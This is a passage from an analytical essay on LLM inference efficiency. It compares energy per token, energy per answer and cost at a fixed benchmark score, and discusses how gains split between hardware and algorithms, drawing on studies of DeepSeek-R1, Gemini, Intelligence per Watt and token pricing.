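| 2,048 | 405 GB | 671 GB | 0.18 | 0.041 | 4.4x |
| 8,192 | 405 GB | 671 GB | 0.18 | 0.016 | 10.9x |

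The chips read only the experts used for a single request, but for a batch of 256 requests they read practically every expert. Because DeepSeek-R1 is the larger model, it then uses more energy per token than Llama. Llama's efficiency stops improving at a batch size of about 280, when it becomes compute-bound, while DeepSeek-R1's keeps improving up to about 5,100. An operator therefore needs thousands of simultaneous requests to get the full benefit of fewer active parameters. At the largest batch size in the table, eight B200s would have room for only about 1,500 tokens of history per request, so in practice the full benefit requires more than eight GPUs.

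DeepSeek-R1 also performs better in measurements, but these don't isolate the effect of its design. In MLPerf's offline tests of April 2026, a GB300 GPU generated 36 times as many tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1 as with Llama 3.1 405B. Llama's test uses long documents as input, which add a lot of prefill work for each generated token. The 3.56-fold saving that Chung and colleagues measured between two Qwen 3 models is a closer comparison.

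DeepSeek-R1 also compresses keys and values before storing them. Its cache takes about 61 kilobytes per token, compared with 164 for Llama 3.1 70B. If Llama 3.1 70B had a cache as small as DeepSeek-R1's, a B200 could hold about 225 requests of 8,000 tokens at once instead of 83, and energy per token would fall from 0.27 to 0.10 joules.

Other designs make attention more efficient by reading less of the cache. If half of a model's layers read only the latest 4,000 tokens of a 142,000-token history, each step reads about half as much cache. The saving is largest for long agent sessions and negligible for short chats.

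Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation). The small model needs less arithmetic and leaves more time in each step to serve other users. At 100 tokens per second per user, a B200 running a 70-billion-parameter model in FP8 has time to serve seven requests of 8,000 tokens at once. With an 8-billion-parameter model it could serve 55, even if each request's cache were just as large. The small model would produce about eight times as many tokens per joule, but it will usually do worse on difficult tasks.

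### Tokens, answers and ability

Energy per token, energy per answer and the cost of a given level of ability can move in different directions. That cost is the amount needed to reach a certain score with the cheapest model that can do so. The invented models below show how far the three measures can diverge.

| Model | Energy per token | Tokens per answer | Energy per answer | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
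| Old model | 1 J | 500 | 500 J | 40% |
| New large model that reasons at length | 0.2 J | 5,000 | 1,000 J | 80% |
| New small model | 0.05 J | 1,000 | 50 J | 40% |

When a user moves from the old model to the new large one, energy per token falls fivefold but energy per answer doubles. The energy needed for a score of 40% has fallen tenfold, because the small model can now reach that score.

Agents increase the number of tokens further. Koparkar, citing data from the model marketplace OpenRouter, writes that agent workloads use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. If energy per token fell tenfold, an agent task would still use 1.5 times as much energy as a chat request did before the fall. Energy use probably rises less than the token count, since most of an agent's tokens can be cached input, which takes little energy to process. An agent may also finish a job that would otherwise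 have taken many chat requests, so higher energy per task need not mean lower efficiency.

Prices show the same divergence. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that running the best available model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, although prices per token generally fell. The best models had become larger and reasoned for longer. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, improved about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant.

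### What Google's 33x measures

The most detailed figures from a large commercial service are in energy per prompt. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) used power readings from the machines that serve Google's Gemini assistant, and counted host processors, idle machines and data-centre overhead. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules, of which the active accelerators used 58%. The figure would have been 0.10 watt-hours if they had counted only the accelerators in the most efficient tenth of data centres.

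A 33-fold reduction implies that the median prompt used about 7.9 watt-hours a year earlier. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to model improvements and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. Those two factors multiply to 32, which accounts for nearly all of the reduction. Elsworth and colleagues also list more efficient TPUs among the likely causes, together with mixture-of-experts designs, distillation, narrower number formats and speculative decoding. The factor of 23 therefore probably includes gains from serving software and perhaps some from hardware.

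The way Google calculates the median may also exaggerate the improvement. Elsworth and colleagues rank Gemini's models by average energy per prompt, find the model that serves the 50th-percentile prompt, and report that model's average. They chose the median because a few very demanding prompts can distort the mean. But this median can fall sharply when traffic moves between models, even if no model becomes more efficient.

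Suppose a small model uses 0.2 watt-hours per prompt and a large one uses 6. If the small model serves 45% of prompts, the median is 6 watt-hours. If its share rises to 55%, the median drops 30-fold to 0.2, while the mean falls by 17%. Google did not publish the mix of models behind its figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 33-fold reduction came from such a shift. Sending easy prompts to a smaller model saves energy, but the mean energy per prompt across all of Gemini could have fallen by much less than a factor of 33.

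The study also gives no token count or quality score for the median prompt, so readers can't convert the reduction in energy per answer into joules per token or the energy needed for a given ability.

### Accuracy per watt and per joule

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) at Stanford and the cloud company Together AI tried to include quality in the measure. They divided a model's accuracy by the average power its chip drew. They tested models with up to 20 billion active parameters on about a million chat and reasoning questions, one question at a time. For each year, they paired a leading model with a leading chip for local use.

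| Year | Model | Chip | Success rate | Accuracy per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS 120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to models and 1.7 to accelerators. Models account for about two-thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply.

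But accuracy per watt ignores how long the chip takes to produce an answer. Two chips that each draw 100 watts get the same score even if one takes ten times as long and so uses ten times the energy. Accuracy per joule includes the time. It rose 18-fold, with a factor of 3.1 from models and 5.9 from hardware, so by that measure models account for only about two-fifths of the gain.

The model factor is the same in both cases because it equals the rise in the success rate, from 23.2% to 71.3%. In this split, all gains in accuracy therefore seem to count toward models and all savings in power and time toward hardware. That probably understates the models' contribution to energy savings, because GPT-OSS 120B has about 5 billion active parameters, compared with Mixtral's 12.9 billion, and should need less energy per token on any chip. Running both models on both chips would show how much of the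 5.9x comes from the model.

The study also shows how much energy an operator can save by using a smaller model for easy questions. In a simulation of 80.2 million queries, Saad-Falcon and colleagues sent some to small models on Apple chips and the rest to the much larger Qwen 3 235B on H200s. A router that chose correctly 80% of the time cut energy use by 64% compared with sending everything to the large model. The Apple chips were less efficient than data-centre GPUs running the same models, so the saving came from model size. The H200 baseline used a batch size of only 16, so a busy data centre with larger batches would save less.

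### Prices at a fixed score

Far more models have public prices than public energy figures. Gundlach and colleagues collected the cheapest listed token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark to get the cost of a test run. They estimated how fast this cost fell for models with the same score. Their main analysis included only models that improved on earlier ones in score or price.

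| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost, all models (90% interval) | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, after removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3x (2.4–11.5x) | 4.6x | 3.2x |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7x (5.3–25.9x) | 4.7x | 3.3x |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7x (0.7–32.2x) | too few models | – |

Any company can serve an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to cost. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the roughly threefold yearly gain in the last column as progress in algorithms. The programming result is uncertain enough to be compatible with no progress.

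To remove the hardware gain, they multiplied each result by 0.7, as if hardware costs fell 30% a year. But the estimate they cite is a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, which lowers costs by only 23%. Using 23% would raise the remaining gain to about 3.5x or 3.6x, a small change compared with the width of the intervals.

The selection of models matters more. With all open-weight models included, the yearly fall on GPQA Diamond was only 1.2x before the hardware adjustment, and no gain remained after it. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers optimise for other goals, such as speed. That is reasonable, but it means the threefold rate describes the best-value models rather than the typical model.

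Everything the hardware adjustment does not remove counts as algorithmic progress, including better serving software, larger batches and any subsidies. This matters for forecasts because *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the 3.22x result for GPQA Diamond and gives inference prices half the weight in its estimate of efficiency progress.

Gundlach and colleagues note that their rate resembles the 3.1x in *Intelligence per Watt*. The resemblance is weak because their rate is a yearly fall in cost at a fixed score, while the 3.1x is a rise in accuracy over two years, or about 1.8x a year if spread evenly.

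### How much of the 13x could be hardware

A newer estimate from the research group Epoch AI is higher. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that the cost fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics.

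The factors behind a price fall multiply, so hardware's share of the fall is the logarithm of its yearly gain divided by the logarithm of 13. For example, a twofold yearly gain from hardware would account for 27% of the fall and leave 6.5x for everything else. The next table applies this calculation to several possible hardware rates.

| Yearly hardware gain | Basis | Share of the 13x | Left for everything else |
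|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28x | peak FP8 operations per joule, H100 to Rubin | 10% | 10x |
| 1.43x | hardware cost, as Gundlach and colleagues applied it | 14% | 9x |
| 1.52x | peak operations per joule, narrowest dense format | 16% | 9x |
| 2.6x | GB200 over H100, 7x per dollar over two years | 38% | 5x |
| 4.5x | GB200 over H100, 20x per dollar over two years | 58% | 3x |

The rates based on peak arithmetic are too low because they leave out gains in memory and networking. Two of them also measure energy, which is only a small part of the cost of a token. The last two rates are closer to what operators experience, but they include software written for the new machines, and the 20x applies only at high speed per user. They also hold only if everyone replaces their hardware at once, but older chips still generate many tokens, and H100 rental prices rose in early 2026.

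Epoch AI's data on installed chips suggest a rate between these extremes. Its index of inference performance takes account of memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for agent workloads grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while 8-bit compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of installed compute became about 1.8 times as useful for agents. Multiplying this by the 1.43x fall in the cost of compute gives a hardware gain of about 2.5x a year, or 36% of the 13x. The figure is rough because the two rates come from different periods and methods, but a share of about a third seems more plausible than a tenth or more than half.

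Hardware may matter more for abilities that are no longer new. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls 75x a year at first, but only 4.7x a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. On a log scale, a hardware gain of 2.5x a year would explain about a fifth of the early fall and about three-fifths of the later one.

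### Models built for particular chips

These shares are all approximate because developers design models for the chips that will run them. Elsworth and colleagues say Google designs its models and TPUs together, and Koparkar attributes Nvidia's gains to "extreme codesign" of hardware and software. A mixture-of-experts model with hundreds of experts makes more sense when 72 GPUs share a fast network. Training a model to tolerate 4-bit weights saves more energy on a chip with FP4 circuits.

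Hardware-specific improvements are also hard to classify. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that many of them, including quantisation and efficient attention code, lower costs without reducing the number of operations. Measuring algorithmic progress by operation counts would miss these savings, while subtracting a hardware trend from prices would credit all of them to algorithms.

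Even with perfect measurements, the split would depend on the order in which one counts the changes. Here are invented results for two models on two chips, in tokens per joule:

| | Old chip | New chip |
|---|---|---|
| Old dense model | 1 | 3 |
| New mixture-of-experts model | 4 | 30 |

Upgrading both the chip and the model gives a 30-fold gain. If the operator changes the chip first, the chip contributes 3x and the model 10x. If the operator changes the model first, the model contributes 4x and the chip 7.5x. On a logarithmic scale, the chip's share of the gain is 32% in the first case and 59% in the second, although the machines and results are the same.

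Real results show a similar interaction, since Blackwell's lead over Hopper was far larger on DeepSeek-R1 than on dense models. A chip maker that tests only new mixture-of-experts models measures a large gain from its hardware, partly because developers have already adapted those models to its latest machines.
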